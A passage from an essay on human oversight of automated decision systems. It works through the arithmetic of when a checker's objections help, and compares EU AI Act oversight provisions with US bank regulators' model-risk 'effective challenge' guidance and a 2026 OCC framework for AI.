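The checker is equally skilled in every row and corrects 90% of the system's errors. But a system that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, while the checker wrongly disagrees with 98 of the 980 correct ones. A team that always heeded this checker would end up with 100 errors instead of 20.

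A checker can do better by objecting only when very sure, if the checker's confidence is a good guide to accuracy. An organisation can measure how well confidence predicts accuracy.

Extra information helps more. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors come from facts that never reached the system, such as a letter that arrived this morning. A checker who objects only because of such facts, and spots 8 of the 10 cases, cuts the errors to 12 with hardly any false objections. This checker doesn't need to be better than the system at the task as a whole. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had this kind of advantage, and so did Adam Hart, the nurse who saw his patient's dialysis catheter.

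Article 14 concentrates on helping overseers understand the system but doesn't require them to have any other source of information. That omission will matter more as systems improve, because an overseer who has only the same information as the system will have less to add.

### How US bank regulators describe a useful critic

American bank regulators have worked on a related problem for longer than most. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed.

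Effective challenge depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and their pay and appraisals reward critical work. They need technical skill and familiarity with the business. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

This explains much more than Article 26 does about why a competent critic might keep quiet or be ignored. It also offers a way to check influence, since a bank could point to actual cases in which validation led it to change a model or how it used one. Such cases are better evidence than an organisational chart, though they don't quite give a heeding rate because they leave out the objections the bank didn't act on.

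The 2011 guidance also warned that ordinary users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A trader whose model makes a position look safe has little reason to complain about the model, so banks needed criticism from outside the business line too.

These critics mostly examine the model rather than each of its outputs, so they aren't embedded checkers in the strict sense. This helps them, because they can push for the model itself to be fixed. The guidance told banks to track how often staff overrode a model and whether the overrides helped. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment. An organisation that followed this advice would treat a checker's success as evidence of a fault to repair, rather than as a reason to leave the fault alone.

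The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, independence, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. The revised guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

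The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these in November. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It creates no requirements for banks, but suggests closer human oversight where a failure would do more damage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), people who monitor a system should have both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene".

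The American guidance covers incentives and influence, which the European rules barely address, but it is optional and the European rules will be binding. Neither comes with published figures on how many errors its overseers or critics catch. OCC staff used AI to help prepare the November framework, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, though the footnote doesn't specify what that person changed.
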